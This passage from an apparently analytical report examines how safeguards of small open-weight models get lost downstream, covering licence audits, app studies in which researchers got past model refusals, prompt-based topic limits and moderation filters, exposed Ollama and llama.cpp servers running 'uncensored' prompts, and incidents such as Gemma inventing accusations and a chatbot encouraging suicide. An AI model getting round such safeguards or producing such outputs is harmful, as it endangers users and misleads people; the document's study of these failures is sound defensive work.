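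These two figures have different denominators. The 35.5% is a share of all links, including the many between permissive models and permissive projects, where there are no use restrictions to lose. The 4.2% covers only models that started with such restrictions. The comparable survival figure in the 2025 audit is 0.4%. The remaining gap probably comes from the samples. The 2026 audit includes only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. It also counts an application once for each declared dataset behind its model, so models that declare many datasets count more heavily.

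Finding a different licence on an app than on its model doesn't prove that the developer breached the model's licence. A developer can put the MIT licence on the app's own code and still pass on the model's terms, for example by including a copy of the Llama licence. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2025 audit. Their headline conflict rate of 35.5% also depends heavily on how they treat machine-learning licences. It falls to 3.2% under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover the restrictions in those licences.

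The audits contain some evidence that the copies are missing. The scanner can find several licences in one project, and the 2026 audit counts a category as surviving even when other categories appear with it. An MIT project that included the Llama licence should therefore have counted as a survival, if the scanner recognized the text.

But many of these projects may have had no duty to include a copy. Python code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name normally downloads the weights when someone runs it. The project then contains no weights, and its users get them from the hub under the terms on the hub's page. The homework company's app, by contrast, contains the model, so the company would have to include the Llama licence. The audits couldn't show whether it did, since its code isn't public and probably isn't in Python.

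The audits are better evidence that information gets lost. For example, the ai-gradio project uses SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, whose licence forbids commercial use, but declares no licence of its own. A company that builds on ai-gradio gets no warning about the restriction. In *Don't Trust the Label*, 24.9% of the chains whose model had a known licence ended at an application with none.

Permissive licences are often missing too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Even among 462 permissively labelled models and datasets from 15 large, prominent organisations, only seven had both the text and a copyright notice. When a model did have both, applications using it included its copyright notice in only 5.75% of cases.

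Jewitt and colleagues warn that missing documents may leave users without valid permission. An integrator can at least download the standard Apache text, and these licences contain no use restrictions that could be lost. The finding matters for safety because people have a stronger legal reason to keep the licence with a model than any other document. If even the licence is so often missing, a developer can hardly expect a model card or a separate use policy to reach whoever ships the model.

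The audits also cover many models that have nothing to refuse. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which dominates the download counts, is in 1,656 applications.

### Safeguards in Android apps

In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) examined 181 Android apps that used language models. They found the apps by searching Google Play, following news reports and running a classifier over app descriptions. They asked the models a set of questions, including two harmful ones, and inspected the apps' network traffic. They then tried to bypass any restrictions they found.

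They detected some protection against harmful content in 120 apps. One app could have several kinds.

| Protection | Apps that had it | Apps where the researchers got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals or moderation built into the model service | 120 | 98 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 9 | 8 |
| A separate moderation model | 8 | 4 |

Most integrators relied on the safeguards that came with the model, which was usually one of OpenAI's. Only eight of the 181 apps, about 4%, visibly used a separate filter. The real number may be higher, because a filter on the integrator's own server would not show up in the phone's traffic. The other 61 apps weren't necessarily unprotected, since payment walls and protections against tampering limited the testing.

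If an integrator that relies on OpenAI's service in this way switched to an open model on the phone, it would lose any filters around that service.

The numbers in the right-hand column apply to a skilled attacker who can take an app apart, not to a twelve-year-old. Some of the separate filters failed because the app itself decided whether to forward a message after checking it. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend making that decision on a server, where users can't tamper with it. An offline app can't do this, but removing its filter gains an attacker little, because they could download the same open weights from a hub.

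Forty-six apps limited the topics the model would discuss, and the researchers got past the limits in 28 of them. Nearly all these apps relied on instructions to the model, and only four used the design of the app. One of the four, which taught programming, had no box for free text and sent the model only things like the exercise, the learner's code and the error message. The researchers got past this restriction too, but only by contacting the server from outside the app. The homework company could design its app in a similar way.

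They then built a tool to search for insecure apps automatically and ran it on 2,950 apps, each with at least 1,000 installs. The tool gained unrestricted access to the model in 120 of them. It succeeded with all 22 keyboard apps that used software from the company Tappa, because each contained an access key that outsiders could extract. The developers had apparently followed Tappa's sample code, which stored the key in the app.

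This suggests that integrators often use a supplier's example unchanged. If a runtime's maintainers put a small guard model in their sample code, it would probably reach many apps whose makers never read a responsible-use guide.

When the researchers reported the problems, many developers didn't reply or thought them insignificant. Sixteen apps had improved their security by the time the study appeared. One developer said they couldn't change how Google's Firebase service, which the app used, behaved, and suggested reporting the problem to Firebase. They also planned to add extra protection. Another developer overlooked the warning for several months and got in touch after an attack had cost the app money.

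### Models that run on the phone

Few of the apps studied in *LM-Scout* ran a model on the phone. One of those few offered digital companions, and its model was instructed to answer only in English and to refuse programming questions. Standard jailbreaks failed, but the researchers got around the instructions by talking with the character the model played.

In *LLMs in Mobile Apps*, Hau, Hassan and Zhou (2025) surveyed where language models ran in 149 open-source Android apps. They found the apps by searching GitHub for 33 keywords, including the names of models and runtimes, and checking the remaining candidates by hand.

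| Where the model ran | Apps |
|---|---|
| A vendor's service, called through its programming interface | 132 |
| A vendor's website, displayed inside the app | 6 |
| A server set up by the developer or the user | 5 |
| The phone only | 2 |
| The phone or a vendor's service | 2 |
| A vendor's service or a separate server | 2 |

Only four of the 149 apps, or 2.7%, could run a model on the phone. Futo Keyboard, for example, runs a small Llama model through llama.cpp. Maid, a chat app, lets users choose between local models and online services.

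The study examines how developers connect apps to models, not how many use filters, but one of its examples shows the safety settings developers can lose by going offline. AI Study Assistant uses Google's Gemini to summarize lectures and help write essays. A single line of its code passes Gemini a group of safety settings, but llama.cpp, which runs models offline, has no equivalent setting.

The two apps that ran the model only on the phone also changed their model code less often, in a median of 7.1% of releases, compared with 66.7% for apps that called a vendor's service. Hau and colleagues suggest that local models may simply need fewer updates, because no vendor is changing them. The lower rate could also mean that a model with weak refusals stays in an app for a long time. Two apps are too few to draw a firm conclusion. Across the whole dataset, testing was the least common of ten topics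 in developers' notes on changes to model code.

Code on GitHub is also a poor sample of commercial apps. Of the 149 apps, 101 had a single contributor, and at least half had never had a formal release. A company that sells a homework helper would probably test it more carefully, but would be much less likely to publish its code. The share of apps with local models may have grown since the study. Google, for instance, released the phone-sized Gemma 4 models only in April 2026.

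*LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) took apart 3,819 apps that appeared on Google Play between 2019 and 2023, used a language model to interpret the names of their components, and identified 1,366 apps with AI features. More than half of the AI components dealt with images, and the most common task was recognizing objects. All these apps came out before Llama 3.2, so the count doesn't measure how often integrators use small open-weight models like it today. There doesn't seem to be a newer count for app stores.

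*LLMAID* already examines the software libraries inside each app, so researchers could use the same method to look for llama.cpp and other runtimes in current apps. They would find a runtime even if the app downloaded its weights later, but they would still have to test the app to learn whether it had a working filter.

For now, the best recent evidence comes from individual cases. *Less Is More* (2026) describes building small models into Palabrita, an offline word-guessing game for Android. The failures included words with the wrong number of letters, despite explicit instructions, and a 600-megabyte model that kept adding unwanted formatting to its output. If a small model can't reliably follow a rule about word length, the homework company shouldn't rely on a system prompt alone to stop it writing whole essays.

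### Ollama servers open to the internet

A standard installation of Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for such servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries, as SentinelLABS reported in *Silent Brothers* in January 2026.

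Far fewer servers were open at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier snapshot, found 10,600 servers. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned almost every day for a year and found 152,137 different addresses, but an average of only 13,254 a day. Their daily figure is probably somewhat low, because they checked only Ollama's default port and Censys had found more than a quarter of its servers on other ports. The totals may overstate the number of computers, since one computer can appear under several addresses.

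Most of the models were small. SentinelLABS found that the most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters appeared on 26% of hosts, and the two smaller size groups were nearly as common. Almost half the hosts had a model in Q4_K_M, the 4-bit format that largely preserved refusals in Kadadekar's tests.

The most common single model in the scans by Xu and colleagues was the tiny SmolLM2-135M, which appeared on about 6,400 servers a day by January 2026. A model that small makes a poor chatbot, so many of these servers may have been set up for testing. A 5-bit copy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was also among the ten most common.

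SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with standard "uncensored" system prompts that removed safeguards. That is about one host in 870, but the researchers could see system prompts for only about a quarter of the models, according to a Reuters story republished by Carrier Management (2026). Reuters also reported that they judged 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. That category is broader than prompts that remove safeguards, so the figures don't conflict. Neither is a count of models with altered weights, which can answer harmful requests without a special prompt.

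The scans didn't measure filtering directly, but an open Ollama server lists its models, including any guard models. None of the ten most common models Xu and colleagues recorded was a guard model. This is only weak evidence that filters are rare, because the researchers recorded more than 26,000 model names and a filter could also run in separate software. Searching the existing records for Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and similar models could give a better estimate.

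Xu and colleagues chose five known security flaws in Ollama and followed the servers that ran a version older than each fix. By the end of the study, only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded at the same address, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. The share of servers with outdated versions fell for some flaws, but mainly because new servers ran newer software. Some of the missing servers may have upgraded and moved to a new address. Even so, a fix from the runtime's maintainers doesn't reach most running copies on its own. A phone app that carries its own runtime similarly depends on the app's maker to update it.

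A scan can find a reachable server, but it can't show whether anyone offers it to the public as a product. The server might belong to a student who forgot to switch it off. The scans also miss phone apps. They miss servers closed to outsiders too, so they probably overrepresent careless owners.

In the year-long study, ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 46.69% of the daily observations. Xu and colleagues suggest that such companies could warn their customers and change unsafe default settings. Ollama's maintainers could also help, because the usual setup for their official Docker image, a ready-made package for servers, accepts outside connections. Home computers are harder to deal with because, as SentinelLABS notes, security teams often have no legal or contractual power over them. SentinelLABS also couldn't classify the network type of 19% of hosts.

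### What the companies told Reuters

Reuters asked several companies about the findings. A Meta spokesperson declined to answer questions about developers' responsibility for later abuse of open models, or about how people could report concerns. The spokesperson instead pointed to the company's Llama protection tools and its Responsible Use Guide.

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads Microsoft's AI red team, said that Microsoft assesses the risks of self-hosted and internet-exposed models before release and monitors for new kinds of misuse afterwards. He also called for "shared commitment across creators, deployers, researchers, and security teams", but did not say which of them should make sure a filter is running. Ollama did not respond, and Google and Anthropic did not answer questions.

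Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that developers are not responsible for every misuse of an open model. She thinks they still have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms, document the risks, and provide tools and guidance. Meta can reasonably say it provides tools and guidance, but neither the scans nor the app studies show how many people who run Llama use these resources, and Meta did not give Reuters a figure.

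## Reported incidents

Scans and app studies can show that a filter is missing, but not whether anyone was harmed. Incident reports sometimes show harm, but they seldom name the model inside the app. A reliable source names the model in each of the five cases below. Two involve image or speech models instead of chatbots, and one involves language models too large to count as small.

| Incident | Open-weight model | Who offered it to users | What failed or was missing | Who acted |
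|---|---|---|---|---|
| False allegations about a US senator, 2025 | Gemma 3 | Google | A check on claims about real people | Google, on its own website |
| Leaked sexual role-play, 2025 | Three models with 70 billion parameters or more | Unknown server operators | Access control and, separately, refusal and filtering | UpGuard published its findings |
| Death of a Belgian man, 2023 | GPT-J, fine-tuned | Chai Research | A safe response to talk of suicide | Chai Research, after newspaper enquiries |
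| Sexualized portraits, 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Prisma Labs | An image filter | Prisma Labs, which announced a filter |
| Invented text in medical transcripts, 2024 | Whisper, fine-tuned | Nabla | A way to check the text against the recording | Nabla, which said it was reducing the problem |

### Gemma's false allegations about Marsha Blackburn

At a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn questioned a Google executive about false claims that Gemma had generated about the activist Robby Starbuck. The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about another case. When asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, Gemma had generated a false story of sexual misconduct during a 1987 election campaign, with links to news articles that didn't exist. Nobody had made such an accusation, and her campaign took place in 1998.

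Google announced on 31 October that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. According to VentureBeat, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, although AI Studio requires users to declare that they are developers. Google described the Gemma models as "not meant for factual assistance or for consumers to use". Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API.

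AI Studio is Google's own hosted tool for developers, not a third-party app, so Google was the model developer, the integrator and the platform. The case therefore can't show what happens when separate parties each leave safety work to another, but it does show that a developer can do much less about downloaded copies of a model than about its own service.

Normalization would not have helped, because the question was in ordinary English. The model could have refused to discuss crimes by real people, or said that it knew of no such accusation. An output filter can detect that a reply accuses a named person of a crime, but it can't determine whether the accusation is true without looking it up. A simple program could at least have tested the links, some of which led to error pages.

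Blackburn was not satisfied with Google's answer and sent a second letter. Her press release about it, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), quotes her telling Google that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. By her account, Google had called such errors unavoidable in language models and considered it sufficient to remove the model from AI Studio.

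She was right that the removal couldn't affect the weights on model hubs, the versions other people had converted, or the apps that contained them. The Gemma terms gave Google the right to restrict use remotely, but that right had no practical effect on a file on someone's phone. If the homework company had shipped Gemma 3, a pupil could have asked the same question the day after the removal and received a similar answer.

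Her other arguments are weaker. She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, but that figure is probably the number of downloads, not people. She also wrote that Gemini, Google's main closed model, didn't invent an accusation when asked the same question, and took this as proof that Google could have prevented the harm. But Gemini can use search, while Gemma had no retrieval tools, according to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter*. An offline app can't look anything up either, so its integrator can't simply copy what works for Gemini.

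Google's distinction between developers and consumers is also hard to maintain for an open-weight model. According to a TechCrunch article reissued by the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025), Google promotes Gemma as a family of models for developers to integrate into their own products. Some users of those products will ask factual questions. If Google expects integrators to prevent such questions or add their own checks, it needs to tell them before they build.

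Blackburn's letter doesn't identify the version of Gemma, its settings or the person who typed the question. VentureBeat identifies the withdrawn model as Gemma 3, but Gemma 3 models vary widely in size, starting at 270 million parameters. A single answer also can't show how often the model would make the same kind of claim.

Starbuck sued Google in October 2025. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). At that stage the court had to accept Starbuck's factual claims without deciding whether they were true. The opinion lists 22 statements but groups Gemma with Google's closed products under the name "Google AI", so a reader can't tell which statements, if any, came from an open-weight model.

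### The llama.cpp role-play leak

In March 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) looked for llama.cpp servers that anyone on the internet could reach and found about 400 at any one time, far fewer than the Ollama servers in the scans described earlier. Outsiders could read the prompts on 117 of them. Most of these were of little interest, because 50 showed a standard test question about physics and 44 had no recorded prompt.

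Three servers held long sexual role-plays. The researchers checked two of them every minute for a day and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios. Five scenarios involved children, and some text described fictional children aged 7 to 12 in sexual situations.

The servers had two separate problems: they leaked users' messages, and their models produced scenarios about children. The leak came from a debugging function called "slots", which displays the text that the server is processing. Llama.cpp's documentation strongly advises against enabling it on a live service. The operators could have stopped the leak by switching slots off or requiring a password, but the models would have gone on producing the same text. A working content filter could have stopped the scenarios about children, though not the leak of other messages.

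Nothing in UpGuard's account suggests that anyone used altered characters to get past a check, so normalization probably played no part. The models did not refuse, but UpGuard doesn't explain whether someone had removed their refusals or they had never been trained to decline such requests. If the operators had a filter, it let these scenarios through. The researchers couldn't test for one because they only read messages.

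Several parties could have prevented the content. Narayanan and Kapoor say every model should refuse to make sexual images of children, and the same reasoning applies to this text. The original developers and the people who fine-tuned the models could have trained them to refuse it in every setting. The operators could have run a guard model, which would have needed relatively little extra memory. The three models, Midnight-Rose-70B, magnum-72b and L3.3-Nevoria-R1-70b, each need about 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, and the largest guard discussed earlier would add about 6.

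UpGuard published its findings and advised companies to configure the software securely. It did not name the operators or report that any of them had fixed their servers. It is unclear whether the servers ran commercial services or private projects, although UpGuard thought the amount of text might indicate real use. None of the models would fit on an ordinary phone, but a phone app built with llama.cpp would also have no content filter unless its maker added one.

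### Chai, Lensa and Nabla

The closest case to the homework helper dates from 2023, when a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza in the app Chai. Chai Research, the company behind the app, had built its model on GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. GPT-J counts as small because it has 6 billion parameters, according to Replicate's *GPT-J-6B*.

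Chai Research had fine-tuned the model several times, partly on people's ratings of its replies. Co-founder Thomas Rialan said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was his company's work (Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023)). Integrators seldom accept responsibility for a model's behaviour so plainly. His statement fits Buytaert's rule, since Chai Research chose the training, the audience and the filters.

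The app had a filter for sexual content, which users could turn off, but no filter for suicide. When reporters at the newspaper De Standaard posed as a depressed person, the chatbot encouraged suicide and the app suggested no source of help (De Standaard, *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide*, 2023). The reporters sent the company a screenshot, and within days the company added a message with helpline details.

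That message appeared beneath the chatbot's reply and didn't necessarily replace it. When Vice tested the updated app, the model still gave very harmful answers to explicit requests. An output filter that withheld such replies would have done more, as would training the model to decline and offer support. Chai Research had a handful of employees and said it had 5 million users, so a small team can reach a large audience before it has basic safeguards.

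The man's widow believes he would still be alive without the conversations, and the surviving messages show the chatbot encouraging him. De Standaard reports that he had a history of psychological difficulties. The published accounts can't establish how much the chatbot contributed to his death. They also don't make clear who wrote the character's instructions, because Chai had a default character called Eliza and several user-made ones with the same name.

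The image app Lensa, made by Prisma Labs, used the open image model Stable Diffusion to turn users' photographs into portraits (Miltner, 2024, *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society*). Stable Diffusion's developer supplied a filter, but Prisma Labs apparently didn't use it. In December 2022, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä found that 16 of her 100 portraits were topless and another 14 showed her in revealing clothes and sexualized poses (Popular Science, *The good and the bad of Lensa’s AI portraits*). She had not asked for such images, so checking users' requests would not have prevented them.

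A spokesperson for Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, said the company had released the original model with a safety filter. Lensa did not appear to have used it, the spokesperson said, because the filter would have removed such images (MIT Technology Review's *The viral AI avatar app Lensa undressed me* (2022)). That was an inference from the results. Stability AI also had an interest in shifting the blame, and the filter may have worked less well than the spokesperson assumed. Lensa's developer, Prisma Labs, then said it was building a filter that would blur nude images and let users decide whether to open them, according to Business Insider. If Stability AI was right, Prisma Labs could have had a filter from the start.

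The third case involves Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-to-text model. *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reports that the company Nabla fine-tuned Whisper on medical language and built it into a tool for recording doctors' appointments. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, which had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits.

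The transcription model Whisper sometimes adds words that nobody said. In one study, researchers found 187 such additions in more than 13,000 short, clear recordings, or about 1.4 per 100 recordings. They judged nearly 40% of the additions to be harmful or concerning. In one transcript, the model invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". Refusing harmful requests does little to prevent this kind of error, because the speaker hasn't asked for anything harmful, so someone has to check the transcript against the recording.

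Nabla's tool erased the audio, which the company said it did for data safety. Clinicians had to edit and approve each note, but they had only their memory to check it against. Deleting the recording protects patients' privacy, but a clinic could keep it until the doctor approves the note, which would preserve most of that protection and still allow a check.

OpenAI had warned against this type of use, but less firmly for the open model than for its own service. It told Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, that its policies prohibit using Whisper through its API in certain high-stakes decisions. For the downloadable version, the model card only recommends against use in high-risk domains. Nabla said it knew about the problem and was working to reduce it. Burke and Schellmann don't report any patient harmed by an invented passage in Nabla's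 notes, and the error rates come from tests of Whisper, not of Nabla's altered version.

### The limits of incident data

Many other incidents may involve open-weight models, but nobody outside the companies can tell. OpenAI banned the toy maker FoloToy, which later claimed that its products used OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1 models. OpenAI told the consumer group PIRG that the ban was still in force. According to Futurism, FoloToy may have lied, opened another account or switched to one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Parents whose child gets a disturbing answer from such a toy can't know which company trained the model. *Knives, kinks, and shooters*, by the security company Kaspersky, reports that the maker of a $199 toy robot was unwilling to say which language model it used.

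San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that make fake nude images of real people and blamed altered open-source image models (San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025)). According to the complaint, older releases keep circulating after developers add safeguards to new ones. A deputy city attorney said it wasn't entirely clear which models the sites used, but that early versions of Stable Diffusion were likely capable of making such images (Government Technology).

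The city could still act against the people who ran the sites. Ten sites went offline or became unavailable in California, and one operator agreed to a settlement (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*). The city attorney also told Apple and Google to remove 13 similar apps from their stores (ABA Journal, *Apple, Google benefit from harmful 'nudify' apps, San Francisco argues*). An authority can therefore stop an app without identifying its model, but developers can't learn from the case whether their safeguards failed. The EU has since banned such apps.

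When a source names a model, others may repeat the name wrongly. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) blames ChatGPT in its headline but names GPT-J in the article. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), names GPT-J in its summary and then calls the chatbot "ChatGPT-based". Someone searching by model could easily count this as a closed-model incident. The same monitor's headline for the Blackburn case, *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025), suggests that Gemma became unavailable, but Google had removed it only from AI Studio.

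The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has similar problems with the llama.cpp leak. Its entry, incident 1020, mentions hundreds of role-play scenarios, but UpGuard counted 108. The entry also names Meta's LLaMA instead of the three models UpGuard identified. (The "L3.3" in one of their names probably refers to Llama 3.3, so that model may be based on one Meta trained.) An automatic classifier filed the incident under privacy, so a researcher who looked only at the harmful-content category would miss it.

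The database's *Gemma AI* page lists the Starbuck lawsuit. A search there for Blackburn's complaint might return nothing, though the database may file it under another name. These collections are useful for finding cases, but readers have to go to the original reports to learn which model failed.

Harm on an offline device is even less likely to reach a database. The role-play became public only because the servers were leaking and UpGuard could see the content. In the Belgian case, the man's widow had his messages and gave them to a newspaper. A child who gets a bad answer from the homework helper may tell nobody, and the company has no record of the conversation. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports that companies behind open-weight models do not know how people are using them.

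Reporters can still test an offline app by installing it and asking it questions, as De Standaard and Vice did with Chai. But they need a reason to choose that app out of the thousands in a store, and they usually get one only after something has gone wrong.

News coverage also favours shocking cases and well-known people. Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio within days of a senator's complaint. Starbuck alleges that he first alerted Google to false statements in December 2023 and that its products were still producing them in October 2025. Someone with no public profile might never find out about a false accusation, particularly if it appeared on another person's phone.

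A small number of reports is not evidence of safety. Suppose 300 pupils a year get a seriously harmful answer from an offline app, and each case has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching a newspaper. In 55% of years, no newspaper would report any of them. Incident counts also can't show that open-weight models are more dangerous than closed ones, because nobody knows how many conversations people have with each kind.

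## What the law assigns to each party

A family can sue over a harmful answer even if the press never reports it, provided the family can identify whom to sue. In both the EU and California, that will usually be the integrator. EU law mainly requires the developer of a small model to provide documents, and neither jurisdiction has a general rule requiring anyone to normalize a child's question or filter the reply.

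### The model developer's duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks and go into many products, while an AI system is something people use, such as an app with a model inside. Under the Act, the provider of either one is whoever puts it on the market under their own name. The rules also cover providers based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so they apply to Meta and Alibaba as well as Mistral.

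According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give integrators information about what the model can and can't do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. A provider from outside the EU needs a representative there.

A free and open-source release is exempt from the two documentation duties and from the need for a representative, but it still requires the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

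The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit the exemption to models whose licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute them. A licence that requires extra permission above a certain number of monthly users doesn't qualify. Llama 3.2's licence sets that threshold at 700 million, so Meta probably can't rely on the exemption, even though almost no integrator will ever be that big. Apache 2.0 and MIT should qualify easily. A licence can include proportionate safety restrictions and still qualify.

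To keep the exemption, the developer can't charge for the model. The Commission treats a demand for personal data the same way, unless the data are used only to keep the model secure, so a developer whose download page asks for contact details might lose the exemption.

An exempt developer still has to publish information about using the model, including its capabilities, its limitations and the instructions an integrator needs. Someone who uploads weights with an almost empty model card may not qualify for the exemption. But the Commission doesn't list refusal rates among the required information, and none of these duties requires the developer of an ordinary small model to train it to refuse anything.

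When a developer uploads a model to another company's hub, the developer is the provider, not the hub. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a recall, though this wouldn't remove copies already downloaded. An integrator can complain to the Commission's AI Office about a provider that breaks the rules.

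A complaint wouldn't help the homework company much now, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. These include Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4-mini.

### Which small models are general-purpose models

The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. For an ordinary language model, it estimates the operations as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold, while one with 4 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³, just above it.

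The table applies this formula to figures from the developers' model cards and technical reports.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.135 billion | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | No |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | No |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | 9 trillion | 6.6 × 10²² | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10²² | Just below |
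| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | Just above |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | 9 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | Yes |

The amount of training data matters as much as the model's size. Qwen3-0.6B is above the threshold and the larger Gemma 3 4B is not, because Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B on nine times as many tokens. None of these models comes close to the systemic-risk level. Qwen3-4B would need about 12 times as much training to reach it.

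The Commission allows a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of its worked examples is an unnamed model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours to train on Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta's model card gives the same number of hours for Llama 3.2 1B. The Commission assumes the chips ran at half their top speed and gets 6.5 × 10²³, which is about ten times the estimate in the table and well above the threshold.

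The chips may have done much less useful work than the Commission assumes. But the Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%, so the two figures can't both be acceptable. Meta could resolve the discrepancy from its training records, but the model card doesn't give an integrator enough information to do so.

The threshold is also only an indicator. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, however much training it had, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be. The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

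### Fine-tuners and converters

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.2 3B, that threshold is about 3 trillion tokens of additional training. If the homework company fine-tunes the model with three passes over 10,000 exercises of 500 tokens each, it trains on 15 million tokens, or 1/200,000 of the threshold.

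If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit. A modifier who reaches it has to document only the change and the new data.

The compute test makes sense as a limit on paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how a change affects safety. Removing a model's refusals takes very little training, and quantizing it normally takes none. Someone who uploads an "abliterated" Llama, meaning one with its refusals removed, will therefore almost never count as a provider under this test, while a university that trained the same model on trillions of words of Finnish might. A regulator could argue that removing refusals changes a model's capabilities, but the information was usually already in the model.

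### The company that puts the app on the market

The homework company is the provider of an AI system, regardless of who trained the model inside it. Since 2 August, chatbots have had to tell users that they are AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Generated content must also carry machine-detectable marks. Under the AI Act, this rule covers text as far as technically feasible, and the company is responsible for finding a method that works in an offline app.

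The rules for high-risk systems are much stricter. They require a provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, test its accuracy and robustness, allow for human oversight and consider the effects on people under 18. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment passed in July, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and employment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

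PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists education as a high-risk use, but the Act itself covers only four educational tasks: deciding on admissions, evaluating what students have learned, choosing the level of education someone will receive and watching for cheating in tests. An app that explains fractions at home does none of these. If the company sold schools a version that marked pupils' work and decided what they studied next, it would probably be high-risk.

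The company would then need help from the model's developer. The Act requires a high-risk provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the Digital Omnibus now explicitly mentions AI models. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the rule would require Google to have a written agreement with every company that puts Gemma 4 into a high-risk product, although Google cannot know who most of them are.

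For a homework helper outside the high-risk category, the AI Act does not require a filter or a minimum refusal rate.

### The ban on nudification apps

The EU legally requires safeguards against one kind of content. The Digital Omnibus bans certain AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date the ban began to apply.

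Under the ban, a provider may not offer a system whose purpose is to make such material, whatever filters it has. A provider of a system with another purpose breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without making significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this and correct misuse.

The European Parliament and Council list refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters, cleaning the training data and limiting how people can use the system as examples of such steps. They don't mention input normalization, but they expect providers to plan for foreseeable ways around the safeguards, which could include altered spelling. A portrait app like Lensa, which produced topless pictures from ordinary photographs, would now need a working filter before its release in the EU.

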